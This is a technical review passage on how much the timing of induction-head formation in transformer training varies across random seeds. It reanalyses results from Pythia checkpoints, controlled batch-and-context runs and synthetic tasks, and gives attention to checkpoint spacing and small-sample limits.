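The study used 16 checkpoints, the twelve up to step 1,000 and four later ones. The paper's list repeats step 1,000 and then jumps to step 50,000, so one of the later checkpoints is unclear. That checkpoint marks the end of the gap in which most of the climb happens.

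The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These high correlations are weak evidence of almost identical timing, because 11 of the 16 checkpoints come before step 1,000, where the curves are nearly flat. Any two curves that rise in the same gap between checkpoints will therefore correlate strongly.

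For example, suppose two heads both score 0.05 at first, then gain 0.1 every 100 steps until they reach 0.8. One starts to climb at step 600 and the other at step 800. At the study's checkpoints, their scores differ only at step 1,000, where they are 0.45 and 0.25. The correlation between the two curves is still 0.99, even though one head emerged a third later than the other.

### Earlier onset in larger models

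Trott found that previous-token heads form slightly earlier in larger models, and that their scores rise more steeply and peak higher. Trott dated the onset to the first step at which the slope of the best score against the logarithm of the training step exceeded a threshold, and averaged the result over a range of thresholds. The onset fell by 0.18 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count, with a standard error of 0.05.

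The paper doesn't give the units of the onset. If both quantities are base-10 logarithms, the heads in the 410M model start to form at a little over half the step count of those in the 14M model. The checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 differ by about the same ratio, so the estimate must depend heavily on how far each curve has risen by step 512.

Another reason for caution is that a steeper climb crosses a threshold sooner even if it starts at the same time. Trott says that the result holds for other thresholds and other definitions of onset, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. But the 410M model also has 384 heads, while the 14M model has 24. The best of 384 heads will tend to score higher, and to pass a given level earlier, than the best of 24, even if the typical head develops at the same rate in both models.

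Still, nine seeds at each size give better evidence for an effect of size than one run per model would. If the effect is real, it might also make induction appear earlier, as built-in previous-token information did in Olsson and colleagues' two-layer models.

It is less clear whether seeds matter more or less as models grow. Using the correlations between curves, Trott calculated the ratio of the distance between the four sizes to the scatter among seeds within each size. The ratio was 11.4 for 14M, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. The 14M seeds are close to each other and far from the other sizes, while the larger models have more scatter relative to the distance between sizes. There is no sign here that the differences between seeds shrink as models get larger.

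### When the heads form and where

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, repeated part of their analysis on nine seeds of the 14M model at all 154 checkpoints. They studied how models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured attention from the noun to the word before it. A previous-token head would also do well on this measure. In the original 14M model, one of the two main heads was mostly of that kind, attending to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb".

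The largest change in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, whichever head was strongest. This fits the onset Trott found, since an increase that begins near step 1,000 would probably be steepest soon afterwards.

It also roughly limits the spread. If the true dates all lie between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the relative spread is at most about 35%, and it would be about 19% if the dates were spread evenly. The limit is not strict because this gap is twice as long as the one before it, so a head that climbed steadily from step 700 to step 1,600 would also show its largest change in this gap.

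The location of the heads varied much more across seeds. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott found previous-token heads in the same two layers of the 14M model, and more variation in relative depth between model sizes.

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model does. But an induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head it relies on, so in a six-layer model a previous-token head in layer 4 leaves fewer layers for induction heads than one in layer 3. Even so, the layer made no visible difference to the timing.

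Each PolyPythias seed changes the data order and packing as well as the initial weights, so Rivière and Trott's description of the seeds as models with different initial weights that saw the same sequence of tokens is not quite accurate. The initial weights plausibly affect which layer the circuit forms in, but these runs can't confirm it because the data order and packing changed too.

This variation is one more reason to score every head in every run when comparing seeds.

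### Separate seeds for data and initial weights

Six other 160M runs each change only one source of randomness. According to the card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three keep the original run's initial weights and change the data order, and three keep its data order and change the initial weights. The original run belongs to both groups, so each group has four runs. Van der Wal and colleagues list these models among their downloads but do not count them in the 45 new runs they describe.

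*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used all six, along with seeds 1, 3 and 5 from the main set. It studied a temporary failure on the indirect object task, in which the model should prefer "Mary", mentioned once, to "John", mentioned twice. For a period early in training, Pythia models prefer "John", and their accuracy in choosing between the two names falls well below 50%.

The dip occurs because some heads start copying the repeated name to the output before another head starts suppressing it. In the official 160M model, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin chose heads by their effect on the model's preference between names, so the copying heads may not be induction heads. The dip is still a useful landmark from about the same stage of training.

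All nine extra runs had the dip. The table gives each run's lowest accuracy at any checkpoint, which the paper calls the floor.

| What the seed changes | Accuracy at the floor, three runs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 30.7%, 14.7%, 25.3% | 16.0 points |
| Data order only | 30.7%, 19.3%, 36.3% | 17.0 points |
| Initial weights only | 29.0%, 35.7%, 27.3% | 8.4 points |

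Replacing the second "John" with a third name moved the model's preference towards the correct answer in all nine runs, so each of them was sensitive to the repetition.

Changing the data order while keeping the initial weights fixed moved the floor by up to 17 points. This suggests the data seed affects early behaviour, perhaps more than the initial weights do. But three runs per group are too few to tell which matters more. If both had the same effect, a difference in spread at least as large as the one observed would still occur about 40% of the time.

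The depth of the dip also doesn't show when it happened, and the paper doesn't give the step at which each of the nine runs reached its lowest point. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, differences in depth are hard to separate from differences in timing. A run whose lowest point falls between two checkpoints will seem to have a shallower dip than one whose lowest point falls on a checkpoint, even if the two curves have the same shape.

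Computing a prefix-matching score for every head in these runs would help separate the effects of the two seeds on induction, which a test of the deterministic theories requires. The estimates would be rough, because with four runs per group, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation spans about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Many of the runs would probably also cross any threshold at the same checkpoint.

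Dahiya and Blondin found a similar sequence in two independently trained GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, both models were sensitive to the repeated name in the harmful way, and the head that later became the suppressing head had almost no effect in either. That head was number 10 in layer 10 of one model and number 7 in layer 10 of the other. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so the two runs agree on the location as closely as they could. The models recovered at different times.

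### A 160M run with checkpoints every 50 steps

The released Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to follow the dip in accuracy closely, so Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160M model. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. The official 160M model has its lowest measured accuracy at step 2,000, but its true minimum could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the two results are compatible. The new run probably reached its minimum somewhat later, though, because the official model had begun to recover by step 3,000, when the new one had only just passed its lowest point.

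The two abilities emerged further apart in time than the dip alone would suggest. In the new run, the copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint in that test, so they must have formed before then. The suppressing heads as a group did not reliably help until step 6,000.

The gap between the official and the new run reflects more than the seed. Dahiya and Blondin report in their model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), that they trained the new model on the deduplicated Pile and for only 10,000 steps. Its loss on held-out text differed most from that of the official deduplicated model at step 1,000 (by 0.287), which is about when induction heads form in Pythia. From step 2,000 onwards, the difference was at most 0.056.

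With checkpoints every 50 steps, researchers could date the rise of a prefix-matching score near step 1,000 to within about 5%, instead of the factor of two that the public suite allows. But this is only one run, and to measure the relative spread in timing at that resolution, they would need several more like it with the same data and learning-rate schedule.

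## Controlled training runs that vary batch, context and model size

Researchers who train their own models can change one setting at a time and start saving checkpoints as early as they like. Aoyama and colleagues did this with GPT-2-style models and presented the results at ICML 2026. They found that the number of sequences per batch and the length of each sequence predict when induction heads emerge, and that model size makes no significant difference to the timing.

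Most runs used a model with 50 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Others used models with 125 million parameters (12 layers) or 350 million (24 layers). Each run used 1 billion tokens of English web text and the same peak learning rate. The researchers saved 30 checkpoints per run and dated emergence by the first bend in the best head's prefix-matching score.

### Effects of batch and context size

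Each training step, or update, processes a batch of B sequences of C tokens, for a total of B × C tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, then varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16.

Every increase in batch size reduced the number of updates before the bend, as did every increase in context size among the runs where induction heads formed. But the number of tokens before the bend rose, because each update used more text. Batch size had no clear effect on how steeply the score climbed after the bend. Shorter contexts made the climb slower, and no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Over 95% of sequences that short contained no repeated word pair, so the model had almost no examples of copying to learn from.

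The fitted law for the number of updates at the bend is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each update gives the number of tokens:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Both fitted exponents in the first equation lie between 0 and 1. Both would be 0 if emergence depended only on the number of updates, and 1 if it depended only on the number of tokens processed. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by 23% but increases the tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

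The batch exponent helps test whether equations without randomness can explain the timing. Gradient flow follows the average gradient, which doesn't depend on batch size, so at a given learning rate it predicts the same number of updates for every batch size. In the runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, the number fell about fourfold as the batch size rose from 16 to 512. Gradient noise, which is larger in small batches, is a plausible reason. But noise could delay every run by a similar amount, so this result doesn't show that noise makes the timing differ between runs.

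The learning-rate schedule complicates the comparison. The rate declined over the full billion tokens, which is about 61,000 updates with a batch of 16 and 1,900 with a batch of 512. The bend came about 5% of the way through training with the smaller batch and 43% of the way through with the larger one, when the rate had already dropped noticeably. At a constant learning rate, the effect of batch size might be larger.

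### How the regression treated model size

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models: 15 versions of the 50M model, seven each of the 125M and 350M models, and six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B. They took logarithms, which turn a power law into a straight line, and used ordinary least squares. Their first regression also included the parameter count M:

$$\ln U = 13.27 - 0.368\ln B - 0.615\ln C - 0.003\ln M$$

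Batch and context size were both highly significant. The coefficient for model size had a standard error of 0.063, more than 20 times the estimate, and a p-value of 0.97, so the law was refitted with only batch and context size.

They repeated the analysis with three other measures: how much the best head's output favours the correct token, how often the model's top prediction is correct, and the correct token's average rank. Model size was not significant for any of them, though the estimate for average rank was in the direction of later emergence in larger models (p = 0.19).

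The law's predictions correlate with the observed token counts at 0.986, partly because both counts include the factor B × C, which varies several thousandfold across the runs. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is a harder test. The law has only two inputs but still did well when Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to 28 models and predicted the other seven, explaining 77% to 93% of the variance, depending on which models they left out.

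### The prediction for Pythia

Every Pythia model trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The law gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{1{,}024^{0.37} \times 2{,}048^{0.62}} \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 390$$

At 2.1 million tokens per update, the bend should come after about 0.8 billion tokens. (With unrounded coefficients the answer is 410 updates, or 0.86 billion.)

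Tigges et al. and Yin and Steinhardt both placed Pythia's induction heads at around 2 billion tokens, more than twice the law's figure. The dates are compatible because the law's figure marks the start of the curve's climb, while the other studies looked for heads that were already clearly doing induction.

Pythia's checkpoint spacing widens the gap. If a head has barely begun to strengthen at the 1.07-billion-token checkpoint, as Xu found in Pythia 1B, the next checkpoint that could show a strong induction head is at 2.1 billion tokens.

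This is only a modest success for the law, since six of the 35 models behind it were Pythia models.

### The prediction for OLMo 1B

Xu's list of checkpoints implies that OLMo 1B also used about 2.1 million tokens per update. Ai2 gives a context length of 4,096 tokens for this release, which would mean 512 sequences per batch. With these values, the law predicts a bend after about 330 updates, or 0.7 billion tokens. If the batches had the same number of sequences and context length as Pythia's, the prediction would be 0.8 billion, so it depends little on how each batch's tokens are divided into sequences.

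Xu's date for OLMo 1B, 23 billion tokens, is about 30 times later than the law's. But Xu's three-head rule also gives a date for Pythia 1B that is nearly eight times later than the law's, so the rule and the checkpoints Xu sampled can probably account for much of the gap. After that, the two models still differ by roughly a factor of four.

Some of that remaining difference may be real. The law has no term for the learning rate, and a long warm-up, during which the rate rises from near zero, would probably delay the circuit's formation. The context of 4,096 tokens is also twice the longest context in the regression. Less repetition in the data is a weaker explanation, since it mainly affects the slope of the climb.

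The public checkpoints can't settle this, because the first one comes well after the predicted bend. Even if no head had passed Xu's threshold by that checkpoint, the rise could have started early and been unusually slow.

### Three seeds at six settings

Aoyama and colleagues trained models with two more seeds for each of six combinations of batch and context size. They do not specify whether the seed changes the initial weights, the data order or both.

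The paper describes the resulting averages as numbers of updates, but they range from 2.910 to 4.308, so they must be logarithms. Base 10 fits, since 10 to the power 4.308 is about 20,300 updates, reasonably close to the law's 15,600 for that setting, while a natural logarithm of 4.308 would mean only 74 updates.

The standard deviations, from 0.008 to 0.064, are therefore also in base-10 logarithms. Multiplying them by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, gives the approximate relative spread. The table also lists the law's prediction and the gap between checkpoints around the bend, as a percentage of the tokens processed by then.

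| Batch × context | Updates at the bend, average | Law's prediction | Relative spread | Tokens at the bend | Checkpoint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 14% | 21 million | 48% |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 15% | 28 million | 36% |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 7% | 53 million | 19% |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 2% | 94 million | 11% |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 5% | 127 million | 79% |
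| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 8% | 426 million | 23% |

These are the most direct measurements so far of how much the seed shifts when an induction head emerges in language-model training. The relative spread across seeds is 2% to 15%, far smaller than the 25-fold range across the six settings.

But the gap between checkpoints is larger than the spread between seeds at every setting, usually several times larger. Fitting straight lines can locate a bend between two checkpoints if the climb continues over several more. If most of the climb happens inside one gap, many positions for the bend fit the points almost equally well, and the result depends partly on the fitting software. This could exaggerate the differences between seeds or hide them. The problem is worst for batches of 128, where the reported spread is about 7 million tokens and the checkpoints on either side of the bend are 100 million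 apart.

Three runs per setting are also very few for estimating a standard deviation, so estimates as different as 2% and 15% would not be surprising even if the true spread were the same at all six settings. Assuming it is the same, combining the six gives a relative spread of about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 16%. The interval leaves out the error from the checkpoint gaps, and it would be too narrow if the same seed tends to develop the circuit early or late at every setting.

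The law fits the repeated runs poorly at longer contexts and larger batches. It predicts 35% fewer updates when the context grows from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, but the average number of updates fell by only 11%. It predicts a 40% drop when the batch grows from 128 to 512, but the average fell by 16%. Both effects seem to level off, which a simple power law can't capture. Aoyama and colleagues noticed this for batch size and suggest that, beyond some point, a larger batch hardly improves the gradient.

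The effect of context size may even reverse. In some of their runs with a batch size of 128, emergence came later with the longest contexts. They suggest that finding the right earlier token becomes harder as the context grows. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also predicts on theoretical grounds that emergence is slower with longer contexts.

The exponents depend on which runs go into the fit. Refitting the law to these six settings, separately for each seed, gave average exponents of 0.47 for batch size and 0.59 for context size. With those values, the prediction for Pythia is about 330 updates, or 0.7 billion tokens, which differs from the original prediction by less than 20%. The new prediction is a fairer test than the original because the refit included no Pythia models.

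### Four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model

A second set of controlled runs used a much smaller model and saved it far more often. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and without the feed-forward blocks that normally follow attention. They used batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a constant learning rate, and saved the model every 10 steps.

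Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without affecting the loss. They placed a boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing. In the main run, previous-token heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Four more runs, whose seeds gave them different initial weights and batch orders, went through the same first four stages.

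Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of this model in more detail. They report that the stage boundaries differed slightly between seeds, but give no figures. The heads varied more. Two seeds had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two had one of each. The induction heads were in different positions in each seed, except for one shared position.

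Like the Pythia results, this suggests that the seed affects which heads form the circuit more than when they form it. But it doesn't measure the relative spread. The stage boundaries come from a property of the whole network, and Hoogland and colleagues note that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing applied to the curve. A prefix-matching score for each seed would be more informative. With snapshots every 10 steps, a rise in that score at step 8,500 could be dated to within about 0.1%, much more precisely than in any of the other runs here.

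Even within one run, the date of emergence could differ by a factor of four depending on the score used, far more than the seed is likely to change it. Wang and colleagues found that most of the rise in prefix matching happened after step 8,500, while two other signs of the circuit began changing slowly at around step 2,000. These were how strongly the induction heads' weights were set up to read the previous-token heads' output, and susceptibility, a measure of how small changes to a head's weights affect predictions of particular tokens.

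These runs also test the batch-and-context law, because Aoyama and colleagues did not use them in the fit. For batches of 100 × 1,024, the law predicts a bend at about 1,400 updates. If the prefix-matching score began its main climb near step 8,500, that prediction is about six times too early. The prediction does not extrapolate in batch or context size, since the 50M model was trained at almost the same setting, 128 × 1,024, and reached the bend after only 970 updates.

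Something other than batch size and context length must explain this difference. Both models have two layers of eight heads, but the smaller one is a third as wide, lacks feed-forward blocks, handles position differently and has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens instead of 50,257. Its learning rate and training data were also different. Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect timing. The constant in their law therefore probably applies only to models and training procedures similar to theirs.

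### Does model size matter?

The regression found no significant effect of model size on when induction heads form, but Trott found that previous-token heads began forming earlier in larger Pythia models. The regression doesn't rule out a moderate effect, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Its 95% interval for the size coefficient runs from −0.130 to 0.125, which corresponds to between 26% fewer and 33% more updates for a tenfold increase in parameters. If Trott's coefficient uses base-10 logarithms, it corresponds to 34% fewer updates for the same increase, with an interval from about 17% to 47% fewer. The two intervals overlap, although the central estimates are quite different.

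The regression also has less data on size than the number of models suggests. The models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, which is about two orders of magnitude, not the more than three that Aoyama and colleagues report. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models, whose checkpoints near the predicted bend are at steps 256 and 512, so far apart that they could miss a large difference between sizes. EleutherAI also used lower learning rates for the larger Pythia models, which might have cancelled out an advantage of size.

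The runs at 50M, 125M and 350M parameters avoid these problems because they share a peak learning rate and have checkpoints chosen for the purpose. But they cover only a sevenfold range in model size, and the number of layers changes with size.

There are at least three ways the two findings could both be right:

- **The circuit.** Previous-token heads might form earlier in larger models without the induction heads doing so, if something else limits the second step. This can't be the whole explanation if Olsson and colleagues' experiment carries over to ordinary models, because supplying previous-token information made induction appear earlier in their two-layer models.
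- **The score.** The steeper climb in larger models could make Trott's onset look earlier, and the first bend is less sensitive to steepness. Having more heads to choose from is a weaker explanation, because the 350M model has 384 heads and the 50M model only 16, yet the regression found no advantage for larger models.
- **The range of sizes.** Trott's smallest model had 14 million parameters, and its curves differed most from those of the other sizes. If very small models are slow but size stops mattering at around 50 million parameters, Trott would see an effect and Aoyama and colleagues would not.

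The range of sizes seems the most promising explanation. The circuit forms late in the 3-million-parameter model, which fits this explanation, but too many other things differ for this to be strong evidence. Parameter count may also be a poor measure of size for models this small. In the 50-million-parameter model, about three-quarters of the parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and these do not directly add capacity for attention.

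To separate the explanations, researchers could train models with about 3 million to 400 million parameters, using several seeds at each size and the same vocabulary, data and learning rate throughout. They could score previous-token heads and induction heads at closely spaced checkpoints to see whether an early previous-token head leads to early induction.

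## Small synthetic tasks trained with many seeds

Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds at each setting, too few to show the distribution of emergence times. Researchers can train many more seeds on small artificial tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so a hundred seeds would take about half a day. Researchers can also save checkpoints of these models as often as they like, and they know exactly which tokens the heads should attend to.

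However, these tasks are very different from language modelling. Only some require a model to copy from its context. Others, such as addition or comparing images, can show how widely sudden transitions vary between seeds, but they don't measure the induction circuit.

### Three sub-circuits in a labelling task

Singh and colleagues trained a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. Because the labels changed from one input to the next, the model had to copy the right one from the context, which is what an induction circuit does.

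The loss first plateaued while the model split its prediction evenly between the two labels it had just seen. The loss then dropped abruptly to almost zero as heads in the second layer became induction heads.

To find out what was holding the model back, Singh and colleagues fixed some of its activations at ideal values from the start of training and let it learn the rest. They call this clamping. For example, if they clamp an induction head's attention to the correct label, the model only has to learn to copy that label to its output. Tracking scores through an ordinary run is less informative, because every part of the circuit seems to appear suddenly.

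They concluded that the drop depends on three interacting sub-circuits: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of query to key, and its copying of the label to the output. When the other two were already in place, the model learned either matching or copying with little or no plateau.

A toy model shows why learning all three together is slow. It represents the sub-circuits as three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**, whose product has to match a target:

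$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^{*}_i b^{*}_j c^{*}_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The stars mark the target values. The gradient for each vector is multiplied by the other two, so none of them changes much while all three are close to zero. The point where all three are zero is a saddle. From there, a small step of size ε in a helpful direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With only two vectors, the amount would be proportional to ε², so the third vector makes the saddle harder to leave.

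Clamping also showed why harder versions of the task took longer. Adding characters slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full model.

### Seeds and the neural race

Singh and colleagues repeated the work with five initialisation seeds and found the same three sub-circuits. When they changed only the data seed, they saw little or no difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that initial weights matter more than data order, but they don't report an emergence time for each seed.

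Their setup also probably makes data order less important than it is in language-model pretraining, where most batches are new. The learning rate was very low, and there were only 78,400 different training sequences, so each would appear about 13 times in a run of a million sequences.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave a new model the trained first layer of an earlier run and trained only the second layer. The new model learned much faster if both runs had used the same seed. All the first layers they tried contained working previous-token heads, but each run seems to store information about the previous token in different directions, and a second layer from another seed starts out less able to read it.

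They also considered whether heads compete in a "neural race", an idea from Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen. When several pathways in a network can each reduce the loss, the one that learns fastest removes most of the error and leaves the others little to learn from. A head that learns quickly on its own should then become one of the strongest heads in the full model.

Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, and repeated this for each head. Every head could learn the task alone, but at different times and always later than the full model. In their main run, the head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full model and ended up the strongest.

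The rest of the evidence is weaker. Across the 40 heads from the five seeds, heads that learned faster when trained alone tended to end up stronger, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy when used alone after training. In the main run, the second head to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone. Training the fastest head together with one other head at a time almost reproduced the full model's loss curve, but didn't predict the order in which the other heads emerged. A race between heads may explain which one emerges first, and it would make an early first head more likely in models with more heads, but it explains little about what happens after that.

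### How long runs stay on the plateau

Few papers report waiting times for many seeds. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports them for an image task. Each image contains two digits and two items of clothing. If the digits match, the model has to classify the item at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. The difficulty is similar to that of in-context copying, because comparing the digits is useful only as a step towards the final answer.

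A small vision transformer soon learns to classify clothing but chooses between the two items at random. Much later, it suddenly learns to use the digits to choose. Hoffmann and colleagues call this a Eureka-moment and date it to when validation accuracy passes 70%. With their standard settings, seven of ten seeds passed that threshold within the training budget, after an average of 207 epochs. A convolutional network of similar size needed only three epochs with every seed, so the delay comes from the transformer, not the task alone.

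They traced the wait to weak, nearly uniform attention over the digits, which left the query and key weights with very small gradients. Several of their remedies concentrate attention by changing the temperature, which divides the attention scores before the model converts them into attention weights. The table gives the results for ten seeds per setting, with means and standard deviations only for the runs that made the transition.

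| Setting | Runs that made the transition | Epoch of transition | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 of 10 | 207 ± 47 | 22% |
| Longer learning-rate warm-up | 8 of 10 | 206 ± 57 | 28% |
| Stronger weight decay | 5 of 10 | 178 ± 52 | 29% |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 ± 63 | 53% |
| Temperature low, then rising | 10 of 10 | 74 ± 61 | 83% |
| Temperature low throughout | 10 of 10 | 67 ± 59 | 88% |
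| Scores divided by their own standard deviation | 10 of 10 | 28 ± 35 | 124% |

The relative spread is below 30% in every row with failed runs and above 50% in every row without them. Some of this difference may be a real effect of the remedies, and a smaller mean also makes the ratio larger. Two further combinations of remedies succeeded with all ten seeds and had spreads of 28% and 35%. But failed runs have no date, so the calculation leaves out the slowest seeds, and the 22% figure for the standard settings is probably too low.

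The failed runs would probably have made the transition with more training. In a separate test, Hoffmann and colleagues tried nine learning-rate schedules with four seeds each, and only 4 of the 36 standard runs made the transition within the usual training length. When they trained for 3,000 epochs, all four seeds succeeded under every schedule.

Four seeds give only a rough estimate of the share of successful runs. In the same paper's comparison of model sizes, the standard model succeeded with two of four seeds, compared with seven of ten in the main experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, but with so few runs they could have missed a moderate one.

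They also ran two smaller tests. On a number task, a one-layer transformer succeeded with three of five seeds within 10,000 epochs. The other test measured in-context learning on handwritten characters and labels, much as Singh and colleagues did. They trained a GPT-2 model with four seeds, and at least one standard run showed little or no transition. They don't report how much the timing of the transition varied between seeds in that test.

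Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured timing on a task that is much closer to induction. The model reads a list of paired tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and has to supply the second. Transformers usually solve this with an induction circuit. Zucchet and colleagues dated emergence by when accuracy reached 5%, and fitted

$$T = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

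where the two quantities are the vocabulary size and the number of pairs in the input. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait nearly five times as long, and doubling the vocabulary makes it about 1.7 times as long. Both attention layers learned their patterns at the same time, in a single transition.

The law describes the typical wait at each setting, not the spread between seeds. The theory behind it can't predict that spread either, because it assumes that every run starts from zero weights and has no gradient noise.

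### How a fixed budget produces two clusters

A failed run may need more time, or it may have settled on another solution. The results at the end of training can look the same in both cases.

Suppose ten runs stay on a plateau at 50% accuracy for 20, 26, 32, 38, 44, 52, 60, 70, 85 and 110 thousand steps, and each then takes 2,000 steps to reach 99%. If training stops at 50,000 steps, five runs score 99% and five score 50%. The runs differ only in how long they stay on the plateau, but a histogram of their scores shows two clusters, as if there were two kinds of model. If training continued to 120,000 steps, all ten would score 99%.

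More generally, let F(t) be the share of runs that have left the plateau by step t, w the length of the climb and B the budget. The share of runs caught partway up is

$$F(B) - F(B - w)$$

This is close to zero whenever the climb is short compared with the spread of waiting times. An abrupt transition with a wide spread will therefore produce two clusters if the training budget falls in the middle of the spread.

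The budget also distorts the relative spread and the average. In the example, the relative spread is 53% across all ten runs but only 30% across the five that make the transition within 50,000 steps. The average for those five is 32,000 steps, compared with about 54,000 for all ten. A study can avoid this by training until every run has made the transition, or by using survival analysis, which treats an unfinished run's transition time as somewhere beyond the budget.

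### Runs that settle on a different solution

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*) saw both kinds of failure when they trained transformers to learn new classification tasks from labelled images in the input. They created thousands of these tasks by scrambling the images and labels of standard datasets. This is in-context learning but not simple copying, because the image to be classified does not exactly repeat an earlier one.

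In one example from Kirsch and colleagues, the loss stayed on a plateau for about 35,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the plateau in steps, but the model saw more tasks in total before leaving it. Aoyama and colleagues found the same pattern for induction heads. When Kirsch and colleagues used small batches and many tasks, some runs were still on the plateau when training ended at 50,000 steps. They note that these runs might have left it with more training, so the runs may differ only in when they leave the plateau.

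They then trained 32 seeds for each of several numbers of tasks and compared the final losses. Almost every run fell into one of two clusters. Runs in one cluster had memorised the training tasks, while runs in the other had learned a general procedure that also worked on new tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, the seed could determine which cluster a run ended in, and with more tasks every run learned the general procedure.

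This looks like a difference in outcome, because the memorising runs had left the plateau and found another way to reduce the loss. Near the boundary between the two solutions, Kirsch and colleagues also tried using stronger weight decay to make memorising models switch late in training, and none did. But the 32-seed experiment compares losses at the end of training, so it doesn't show how much plateau length varies between seeds.

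Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the most seeds, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each model size, they trained models with 250 seeds on counting and 200 on addition, then tested whether the models could handle longer sequences than those in training. They also used 80 seeds per setting for two language tasks. None of these tasks measures in-context copying.

At some intermediate sizes, the addition models split into one group that handled longer sums well and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of runs above 20% accuracy generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. To check whether scoring whole answers as right or wrong caused this pattern, Zhao and colleagues also used the loss on each answer's worst token, which can vary continuously, and still found two clusters.

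With only one seed per size, a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden gain in ability. Suppose that chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump, with failures at all the smaller sizes and successes at all the larger ones. Another researcher might see the jump at a different size, or find that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose accuracy jumped with size and another whose accuracy rose steadily. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the initial weights are still unrelated.

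The clusters don't all have the same explanation. In one language task, models learn to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. After 600,000 steps, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some scored 0%. The models that scored 0% consistently moved the wrong verb to the front, so they had learned a different rule rather than being slow to learn the same one.

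All the counting and addition models had learned the task at the training lengths, including those that failed on longer sequences. The failed runs may have found solutions that don't extend beyond the training lengths, although more training might have changed this.

The results of the fourth task are the least clear. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times, each time briefly retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near 0% because the model couldn't answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's failed runs might just have needed more training.

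### Repetition in ten Pythia seeds

Failures also occur on a copying task in ordinary language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, tested ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. The prompt is a string that runs from 1 to 9, followed by the same string up to 8, and the correct prediction is 9. The paper dates emergence to the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which 9 is the model's top prediction and the one before it.

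All ten runs at 160M and 410M learned to do this, including the two unstable 410M runs. At the smaller sizes, some runs still gave the wrong answer when training ended at 143,000 steps. The other runs succeeded at widely varying points, with larger models succeeding earlier on average.

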